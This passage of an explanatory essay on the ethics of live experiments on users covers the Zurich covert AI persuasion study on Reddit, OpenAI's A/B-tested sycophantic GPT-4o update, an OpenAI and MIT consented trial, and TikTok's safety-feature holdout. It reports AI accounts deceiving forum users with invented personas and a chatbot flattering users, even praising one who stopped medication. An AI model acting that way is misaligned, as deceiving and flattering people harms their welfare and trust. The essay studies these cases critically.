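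The moderators informed the forum on April 26. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. By April 30 the researchers had decided not to publish, and the university had promised a detailed investigation. Neither Reddit nor the university seems to have announced an outcome. The university withheld the researchers' names, and one of them wrote to a colleague that they were getting dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

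The moderators wanted the paper stopped because publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to run similar experiments. Blocking publication is a reasonable deterrent, but the request came late. The abstract's claim that AI is up to six times as persuasive as people was already circulating widely, and other scientists may never get to check the full data behind it.

The committee promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments. In spring 2026, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) contained a question, absent from the 2022 version, about whether the research might conflict with the norms of a platform or group participants belong to. According to the notes, this often requires working with the group's representatives. Researchers may still depart from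 local rules if they carefully weigh the ethical implications and justify doing so. But a "yes" on the new checklist only makes an application "recommended", whereas the 2022 version required one. In May 2026, the university's page *Research involving Human Beings* still stated that the law does not require ethics review for studies outside the Human Research Act. A team could therefore still run a similar experiment without asking the committee.

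### Asking the community as well as its members

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, thinks the researchers needed the moderators' permission. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she compares the moderators to a school's administration, which researchers have to ask before studying the pupils. This permission is in addition to individual consent. Her conditions for waiving individual consent resemble the US ones, but she would also ask whether the knowledge is worth it and let people withdraw their data afterwards. She thinks the trauma therapist persona probably made the study too risky to qualify, but admits she might not have foreseen it. As with Tessa's generative feature, a committee could not have read the AI's replies in advance.

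An experiment like this can harm a community even if it harms no individual member. People go to r/changemyview to argue with other people, and Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum can serve its purpose if members no longer trust that they are arguing with people. Someone who never encountered any of the 13 accounts may still wonder whether the next stranger who describes a painful experience is real. A university isn't entitled to add hidden bots just because other people can run them too, even if that means members' trust was already misplaced. Members may also have been relying on the moderators' ban to keep the number of bots down.

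Moderators can't consent on behalf of a rape survivor who is about to read an invented story, so their permission is no substitute for asking individuals. Giving moderators an absolute veto would also let a forum that organizes harassment refuse all scrutiny. r/changemyview was not such a forum. Its moderators said they would have refused this experiment, but a moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in.

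The researchers did plan a debriefing. They asked the moderators to let them inform the forum, and were surprised by the angry response. The moderators then waited for the university's reply to their complaint, so someone who had argued with the AI in November might not have learned of it until late April. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), which the committee issued later, requires researchers to explain a deception immediately after collecting the data and to get people's written consent to use any data collected covertly. The Zurich researchers could have sent a private message to everyone whose post they had answered. But they could not have identified everybody who only read the comments, and those readers may include the people at greatest risk.

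### Whether the study needed hidden accounts

The researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Earlier studies used artificial settings and often paid their participants, whereas a propagandist would hide the attempt to persuade. Their worry about AI propaganda was reasonable, and even Logan MacGregor, a moderator who felt violated by the experiment, thought they meant well. They also pointed out that people come to this forum for arguments against their own views, but those people had agreed to hear from other members under rules that prohibited undisclosed AI.

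The researchers' other main defense was that a person had read each comment and that none advocated "harmful positions". The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, so the reviewer either missed this comment or did not consider the position harmful. A reviewer also can't tell from reading a comment who will see it. Whoever approved the survivor's story must have known it was false, so the review was never meant to prevent deception.

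The researchers could have answered part of their question without live users. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview content, which the moderators described as a more ethical method. In such a test, a model can reply to an old post, and consenting raters can compare its reply with what people wrote at the time. This would show whether the AI's arguments look more convincing than human ones, but not whether they change minds, because the raters may never have held the view in question.

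Experiments with volunteers can come closer. In one, about a quarter of participants who believed in a conspiracy theory had abandoned their belief after three exchanges with an AI. The journal Science later attached a notice to that paper about a mismatch between the manuscript and the published analysis. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers' reanalysis found effects in the same direction and of similar size, and the journal was evaluating it. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that laboratory studies had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. The Zurich team could add evidence about people who were not expecting AI persuasion, which is valuable, but much less so than discovering the danger.

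They could have got closer still by asking members to agree in advance to some deception. The researchers would tell volunteers that AI might write some of the replies to their posts over the next few months, without saying which, and would explain everything at the end. They could have ruled out invented trauma and let people exclude subjects they found painful. Volunteers might be more suspicious than other users at first, though probably less so after weeks of ordinary arguments. As at Facebook, there were plenty of people to recruit from, since the final analysis used only 478 posts. If the moderators had still refused, the researchers could have opened their own forum, though with fewer and perhaps less typical participants.

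## OpenAI's live tests of GPT-4o on ChatGPT users

In April 2025, OpenAI tested new versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on some of its users. It released the version that did best in those tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. ChatGPT's users know they are talking to a machine, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, but they usually can't tell which version they are using or whether OpenAI is comparing it with another. OpenAI has published a fairly frank account of what went wrong, and its employees have given reporters more details.

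### How OpenAI tested an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists four kinds of checks on a new model version. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare.

1. In offline evaluations, staff ran the model on prepared sets of questions to test its math, coding, conversation and personality. No users took part.
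2. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to it and judged whether it seemed helpful and respectful.
3. In safety evaluations, staff tested for dangerous behavior. The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model, though staff also tested its answers about suicide and health.
4. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how they used the product.

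OpenAI ran safety evaluations before the A/B test, but it had designed them mainly to prevent people from misusing ChatGPT. It had no test before release for whether the model would flatter an ordinary user who trusted it, although its published rules for the model's behavior prohibited flattery.

OpenAI's account does not mention asking the people in the A/B test for consent, telling them about it afterwards, excluding those who were young or in distress, or setting a stopping rule (a condition fixed in advance for halting the test). As with Facebook's experiment, the Common Rule did not require any of these.

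### How a thumbs-up became a reward

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the model more likely to produce highly rated replies. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects what the model learns.

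For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose someone asks whether a bad business plan is any good, and the model produces an honest reply and a flattering one. The scores and weights here are invented, since OpenAI did not give its own:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total at 80% main, 20% thumbs-up | Total at 60% main, 40% thumbs-up |
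|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The honest reply scores higher with the first set of weights, but changing to the second set puts the flattering one ahead. This can happen even if nobody intends it and both signals are useful. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI believes its changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

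The A/B test could not correct this mistake well because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then judged it largely by whether users approved. A person who has just received a compliment may well give it a thumbs-up, and any harm from acting on bad advice comes after the rating.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new version's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the results of the offline evaluations and A/B tests were good. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call."

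For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidates for the April update, and that OpenAI ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

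By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company pays attention to it because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People often do return for that reason, but they may also return every day because they are lonely, or because only the chatbot tells them they have discovered a secret about the universe. The return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Using it to choose among several candidate models also makes it more likely that the winner will be the one that is hardest to stop using.

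The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing because some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never made a formal finding. Even so, if the employees are right, the testers' doubts are harder to describe as a vague feeling.

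Michelle Meyer defends A/B testing by pointing out that hunches are often wrong, so companies should test them before releasing a change to everyone. At OpenAI, the experts' hunch was right, but a misleading A/B test gave the company more reason to overrule them. This doesn't refute Meyer, who never claimed that a test could answer a question it wasn't designed to address. But it does weaken the assumption that a test will make a harmful release less likely.

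### The withdrawal and the version that replaced it

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained and posted examples of absurd praise, some of which they had provoked as a joke. Other examples were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

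By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The staged rollout from a small test to the full public therefore failed to catch the problem, which public complaints revealed in two days. One likely reason is that users could now compare their experiences, which they can't do in a hidden test. The people who complained were also not a representative sample, and many users may have liked HH as much as the test group had.

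OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known internally as GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. They cite a post in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y". They say OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. If they are right, hundreds of millions of people were still using a sycophantic model after OpenAI withdrew HH, though its flattery was milder.

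### Users in crisis

Altman and other leaders had received warnings before HH existed. In March 2025 they got strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, and Altman asked some of his staff to look into them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company's investigators at the time searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

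The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

These cases show that some people were in serious danger while using ChatGPT, but they can't show how many crises the April update caused. HH was available for only a few days, and some of the conversations had gone on for weeks or months. Some of these people might have become ill even without a chatbot. Reporters find the cases that somebody tells them about, so their count of 50 isn't the total number of cases or a measure of how often they occur.

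OpenAI could have foreseen the general risk. In 2020 its staff debated whether to let Replika, an app for making AI companions, use the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

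### Why an A/B test misses rare harm

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that its figures were rough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence, though the groups overlap.

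The 0.07% figure covers only people who showed signs in one week, whatever the cause. The number who might be susceptible is probably much larger. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

Suppose a new version raises the weekly rate by half, from 0.07% to 0.105%. The size of this rise is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement of what HH did. The number of users needed in each group of an A/B test is approximately:

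n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate in the group on the old version (0.0007) and p₂ the rate in the group on the new one (0.00105). The value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Statisticians call that chance the power of the test. The calculation then runs as follows:

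- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.0007 × 0.9993 + 0.00105 × 0.99895 = 0.001748
- (0.00105 − 0.0007)² = 0.0000001225
- n = 7.84 × 0.001748 ÷ 0.0000001225, or about 112,000 users per group

Return visits are far easier to measure. The same formula gives these results:

| What the test looks for | Old version | New version | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who come back the next day | 30% | 33% | about 3,800 |
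| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.105% | about 112,000 |
| The same signs, as flagged by imperfect software | 0.156% | 0.184% | about 340,000 |

The last row assumes that the software catches 80% of the people with signs and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other people. Those false alarms would outnumber the real cases and hide much of the difference.

If a company sized its test to measure return visits, with 3,800 people in each group, it would expect about three people to show signs on the old version and four on the new one, which is too small a difference to support any conclusion. Even with 10,000 people in each group, the test would detect the rise only about one time in eight. If the company then released the new version to 800 million people, an extra 280,000 would show signs every week.

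OpenAI said only that a small number of people took part in its A/B tests. It could easily have included more, since 224,000 people is less than 0.05% of the 500 million who were using ChatGPT each week that spring. The greater obstacle to detecting a rise in psychosis was that the tests measured ratings, preferences and usage, so even testing every user would not have revealed it.

A larger test that measured the right thing would raise its own ethical problem, because live testing can detect such a harm only by letting it happen to some people. Among 112,000 people on the new version, about 39 more would show signs than if they had stayed on the old one. This number hardly depends on how rare the harm is. A company that tested only heavy users, among whom the signs might be much more common, would need far fewer people, but it would still need about 39 extra cases to detect a rise by half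 with the same power. OpenAI therefore had good reason to look for sycophancy offline first, using invented conversations that put nobody at risk.

### A month-long study that asked for consent

In late 2024, OpenAI had worked with the MIT Media Lab on a very different experiment with GPT-4o, a randomized trial of how using ChatGPT affects people's emotional lives. The trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), recruited American adults through CloudResearch, an online platform for research participants, and paid them $100 for completing the study. An outside IRB approved the plan, and the researchers registered their questions and hypotheses in advance. Participants gave explicit informed consent, including for the use of their conversations.

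The researchers gave each person a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to one of nine groups by combining three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation:

| | Any topic | Set personal topics | Set impersonal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| Neutral voice | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
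| Engaging voice | Group 7 | Group 8 | Group 9 |

Personal topics included what the participant felt most grateful for, and impersonal ones included how historical events had shaped technology. Each week, participants answered standard questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use. The consent form and every survey listed places to get mental health support. The researchers watched for extreme use and saw none.

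The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. The differences were small. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, emotional dependence was 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and loneliness was 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. At the same amount of use, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded with heavier use.

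The researchers randomly assigned each person's chatbot and topics, but people chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse for people than not using it. The final results included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Anyone who stopped because the chatbot upset them would be missing from the results, and the payment for finishing may have kept a few others in the study.

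Getting consent also did not make the trial better at detecting rare harm. At a rate of 0.07%, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The trial could measure changes only in common outcomes, such as loneliness, but its researchers asked participants about those outcomes directly, which OpenAI did not do in its A/B tests.

A companion study by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, partly closed the gap. The researchers used software to label more than three million real ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. The researchers also invited users to take a short survey and received 4,076 responses. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the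 emotional signs, a pattern that an average across all users would have largely hidden.

Months before HH, OpenAI therefore had a tool it could have adapted for its A/B tests. The tool had no label for psychosis and made mistakes, but it could have given some idea of whether people on a new version were becoming more dependent. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its release approval process.

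Both papers came out in March 2025. A month later, OpenAI treated the fact that users returned more often as a point in HH's favor. The finding about heavy use was only a correlation, but it was a reason to check whether more use was good for people before counting it in a model's favor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers also had the idea of suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, according to three employees, and the company shelved the idea for months.

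### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release. Testers' judgment could be enough to block one even when A/B results looked good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. "In some cases" it would add an "alpha" phase, in which users could choose to try a new version before its release.

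The commitment to block releases most directly addresses OpenAI's mistake, since it gives some weight to testers' doubts. OpenAI comes closest to asking for consent with the alpha phase. However, people who volunteer for early versions are likely to be enthusiasts, and OpenAI offered the phase as an addition to its other tests. It could continue its ordinary A/B tests without notifying users, and it did not promise any outside review.

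In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept these promises, because the company had published only general summaries and had not arranged an independent check. Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had told users that they had received replies it later linked to safety concerns. In research, telling them would be part of debriefing. OpenAI had explained the problem on its website, but a user who had stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement might never have read the post.

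There is better evidence that the product improved. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. That October, a team of Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that replies that fell short of the company's own standards had become 65% to 80% less common across a range of mental health topics. Independent clinicians graded some of the tests.

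The pressure to increase use continued. In the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal gives staff a reason to favor any version that brings people back, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI returned to its old way of choosing models.

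In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. That October it defended its safety record by citing parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These may well protect people whichever version they are using, but users can't learn from them that a test is under way. OpenAI also did not explain in the statement what would make it stop a test.

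Less is known about live testing at other companies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI withdrew HH. A developer can run such a test without involving users, so it provides little evidence of how Anthropic compares new versions of Claude on users or what it tells them.

### What the state lawsuits allege

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said at the announcement that companies should not be able to use children "as lab rats" in a race for the most users. Her remark sounds like an accusation of experimenting on people.

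According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states primarily accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting and using children's data without proper consent, meaning permission to process personal information rather than agreement to take part in an experiment. Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI ran A/B tests. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. Iowa has a separate count about testing, but it concerns autonomous agents, which are software that carries out tasks on its own.

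Earlier suits also allege that the flattery was deliberate. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, calls sycophancy a "design feature" and cites the OpenAI and MIT trial as evidence of harm, though the trial can't show that heavy use made people lonelier. Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, alleges in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI intentionally cut safety testing short and knew its design would cause psychosis in some users. OpenAI admits to poor judgment, saying it overlooked a side effect and trusted the wrong measurements, but it does not admit to intending the flattery or knowing that it would make people ill.

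Investigators may learn more about what the company knew. In June 2026, New York's attorney general ordered OpenAI to hand over documents on how it keeps users engaged and on its models' sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Records of the HH test could show how many people took part, whether any were minors, and whether anyone had proposed measuring harm. They might also support a claim James Grimmelmann suggested after Facebook's mood experiment, that experimenting on customers without telling them can itself be a deceptive trade practice.

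## TikTok's decision to withhold a safety feature from 10% of US users

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation software to stop users from seeing one harmful video after another. By early 2022 it had extended the change to 90% of its US users, but it kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version to compare the two groups. Some of the 15 million were minors. Unlike OpenAI, which had tried a new, untested version of ChatGPT on a small group, TikTok left a large group without a protection that nearly everyone else already had.

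The public learned of the decision on August 4, 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek described a confidential TikTok document that a court had sealed. The blog post *The Headline Shook Me* reproduces the article. Members of TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after Bloomberg asked the company about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old user who had died by suicide.

### The safeguard and the holdout

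An algorithm picks the videos in TikTok's For You feed by predicting what each person will want to watch. Someone who lingers on sad videos may get more of them, until the feed contains little else. The Wall Street Journal had demonstrated this with more than 100 automated accounts. One was programmed to engage with posts about depression, and within about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos it received were on sad topics.

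In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to "interrupt repetitive patterns" of videos on subjects such as loneliness and extreme dieting, which it said could be a problem when shown in clusters. It did not disclose that it would keep some users on the old version after releasing the new one, a practice it calls a "backtest".

In the document, staff explained the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU" and other core metrics. DAU stands for daily active users, a figure that investors watch closely. TikTok therefore wanted to know whether a safer feed would make people use the app less. The company told Bloomberg that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended. Both descriptions could be true, because one test can measure both safety and usage. TikTok has published no results, so outsiders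 don't know what the test found about either.

The staff recommended shrinking the holdout to less than 1% of users and limiting each user's time in it to seven days, down from between six months and a year. According to an update in the document, even the smaller holdout would leave at least 1.8 million US users without the safeguard. TikTok says it has since refined how it runs such tests but has not described the changes.

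A former TikTok safety team leader, who worked there at the time but had not heard of the test, told Bloomberg that such experiments are common in the industry. He thought this one's control group was far too large and that the test should have left out minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that TikTok did not respond directly to those points.

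### What the document shows about Chase Nasca

TikTok's software randomly selected Chase's account for the holdout on January 25, 2022, and he died the next month. Staff later reviewed the 7,563 videos TikTok had served him in his last two weeks. Of these, 73% had themes such as breakups, mental health struggles and suicide awareness, but did not break the company's rules. Almost 10% did break the rules, so TikTok should have kept them from every user, in the holdout or not. The staff wrote that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design."

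His assignment to the holdout does not by itself show what caused his death. He had searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness, and the staff thought these searches probably prompted the recommendations. A person who already feels hopeless may look for such videos. Nobody outside TikTok knows how much the safeguard changed other people's feeds, so it is also unclear what he would have seen with it on.

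A school friend noticed that around the time of the assignment Chase stopped sending him funny videos and began sending ones about suicide. The timing is suggestive, but accounts differ on whether the test changed anything for the selected accounts. Bloomberg wrote that the control group kept the old version. If so, the algorithm would have treated Chase the same way on January 25 as on the day before, and the assignment can't explain a sudden change. But *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports the state's allegation that TikTok turned safety features off on the selected accounts. If Chase's account already had the safeguard, his feed could have become worse that day.

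Chase's parents sued TikTok in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from many claims over what their users post. An appeal is pending.

TikTok had an opportunity to disclose the test soon after its staff wrote the document. In written questions after a hearing in March 2023, members of Congress asked the company to list every case in which A/B testing of its algorithm had harmed users. TikTok answered that its content rules also applied during A/B tests. It did not mention the holdout. In the same answers, it said it did not believe that using the platform had caused anyone to die by suicide.

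### The senators' letter and New York's lawsuit

On August 19, 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's chief executive, and Adam Presser, who runs its US joint venture. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) called TikTok's decision to withhold the feature "depraved" and cited it as a reason to pass their Kids Online Safety Act. They asked 13 questions and requested answers by September 1.

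A review board would have asked several of the senators' questions before the test began. The senators asked whether TikTok had assessed the risks, what evidence it had that repeated exposure was harmful, whether it had considered excluding minors, what it had measured, and what it had found. They also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of its effect on engagement, and whether it was still withholding safeguards from minors to measure such effects. The document does not establish their claim that TikTok had "presumably intentionally" included minors. It shows that TikTok selected accounts at random and failed to exclude minors, which was wrong in itself, but not that the company wanted them in the group.

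*Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reported that TikTok did not respond to a request for comment on the letter. A spokesperson had earlier told Bloomberg that the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and was investing heavily in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. On September 2, the day after the deadline, *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) reported that Blumenthal was demanding answers. Neither TikTok nor the senators seem to have published a reply since.

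Letitia James, New York's attorney general, added the holdout to her existing lawsuit against TikTok, and a judge unsealed the new allegations in October. She argues that TikTok gave the people in such tests "an experience that TikTok has made less safe by design". TikTok confirmed in a filing that its tests may involve "a portion of platform traffic that continued to receive the original experience", according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). TikTok denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users.

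New York also alleges that TikTok ran a second kind of test in 2023, on Algo Refresh, a tool that lets people reset their recommendations. TikTok allegedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, and they turned it on believing it worked. The company allegedly compared them with users who had the real tool to see how the tool affected time on the site and advertising revenue. Jones reports that a TikTok product manager had objected in an internal chat, writing that a placebo group "completely conflicts with" a feature meant to give users control.

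If the allegation is true, this test was more deceptive than the holdout. People in the holdout had not asked for anything, whereas some Algo Refresh users may have been trying to escape upsetting videos. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who normally know they may get a placebo, these users had no reason to suspect one, so when their feeds stayed the same, they might have concluded that nothing would help.

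### Withholding a safeguard compared with testing a new feature

TikTok's holdout put at risk the users who did not get the new safeguard. In an ordinary feature test, the risk falls on the small group that gets the change first, and the company doesn't know how the change will affect them. TikTok had already identified the danger, since it had built the safeguard to reduce it.

TikTok's best reply is that the users in the holdout were no worse off than before. The holdout was also better than delaying the release for six months, which would have left all 150 million or so US users without the safeguard. Michelle Meyer's defense of A/B testing makes the same kind of comparison, between the test and something the company could have done to everyone. But TikTok had already released the safeguard to about 135 million people and could have given it to the rest. Compared with a full release, the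 holdout left 15 million people exposed in order to take a measurement.

There is still a good case for some kind of holdout, because safeguards can fail. Users who stop getting sad videos might search for them instead. The safeguard might break up runs of videos that help people, such as the survivors' testimonials in Chase's feed. If TikTok gave the safeguard to everyone and complaints fell, the cause might be the safeguard, better moderation or the end of the school term. The company could keep relying on a useless safeguard and stop looking for a better one. Even Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote that "testing for effectiveness is common practice"; they objected to TikTok's interest in engagement.

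That interest weakens the case for this particular test. A fall in daily use would show how the safeguard affected TikTok's business, but not whether it protected anyone. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safer feed if it had reduced daily use. If so, the 15 million people went without protection so that the company could decide whether to keep it for everyone else.

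### Conditions that medicine would add

Doctors who test a new treatment against the existing one also leave some patients without something that may help them. They can usually justify this only if there is equipoise, meaning that experts are really uncertain which treatment is better for patients. Uncertainty about how well a safer drug will sell doesn't justify keeping patients on a less safe one. TikTok may well have been uncertain about how the safeguard would affect daily use, but equipoise requires uncertainty about what is better for the participants.

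It is harder to judge whether TikTok was uncertain about safety. Pixel Envy argues that releasing the change to 90% of users suggests the company already expected it to work. The split is only modest evidence, since a company might also release a change widely because it seems harmless. TikTok's announcement is stronger evidence, because in it the company said that these videos could be a problem in clusters. TikTok could reasonably have doubted how well the safeguard worked, but it had little reason to think that uninterrupted runs of suicide videos were no worse for a teenager than interrupted ones.

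Medical researchers would also exclude the people at greatest risk. TikTok could have left out accounts registered to minors, although some children lie about their age. Excluding everyone who watches a lot of sad videos would be harder, because the safeguard is for them and a test without them would show little. The former team leader's suggestion would have avoided much of this problem by keeping the safeguard on for everyone for suicide and self-harm, and testing it only on milder subjects such as breakups.

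TikTok could have done some of the testing without users. It could have run automated accounts like the Journal's on both versions and counted how often each account got a run of harmful videos. This would have shown whether the safeguard broke up the runs, though not how people felt or whether they searched for the missing videos.

### How large the holdout needed to be

A larger group gives a more precise measurement, but precision improves slowly as the group grows. Suppose that 70% of TikTok's users open the app on a given day. This figure is an assumption, chosen for illustration. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate of that share, is:

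SE = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the share (0.7) and n is the number of people in the group. For 15 million people, this gives √(0.21 ÷ 15,000,000) = 0.00012, or about 0.012 percentage points. For 1.5 million people, it gives about 0.037 points, so a group ten times as large is only about three times as precise. The assumed 70% makes little difference, because at 50% the first figure would be 0.013 points.

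The next table compares each holdout with the rest of TikTok's 150 million US users, about 105 million of whom would open the app on a given day. The third column uses the same 80% power and 5% false-alarm risk as the ChatGPT example.

| People in the holdout | Standard error | Smallest detectable change in the daily share | The same change in daily users, if it affected everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
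| 15 million (10%) | 0.012 points | 0.035 points | about 52,000 |
| 1.5 million (1%) | 0.037 points | 0.105 points | about 158,000 |
| 150,000 (0.1%) | 0.118 points | 0.33 points | about 500,000 |

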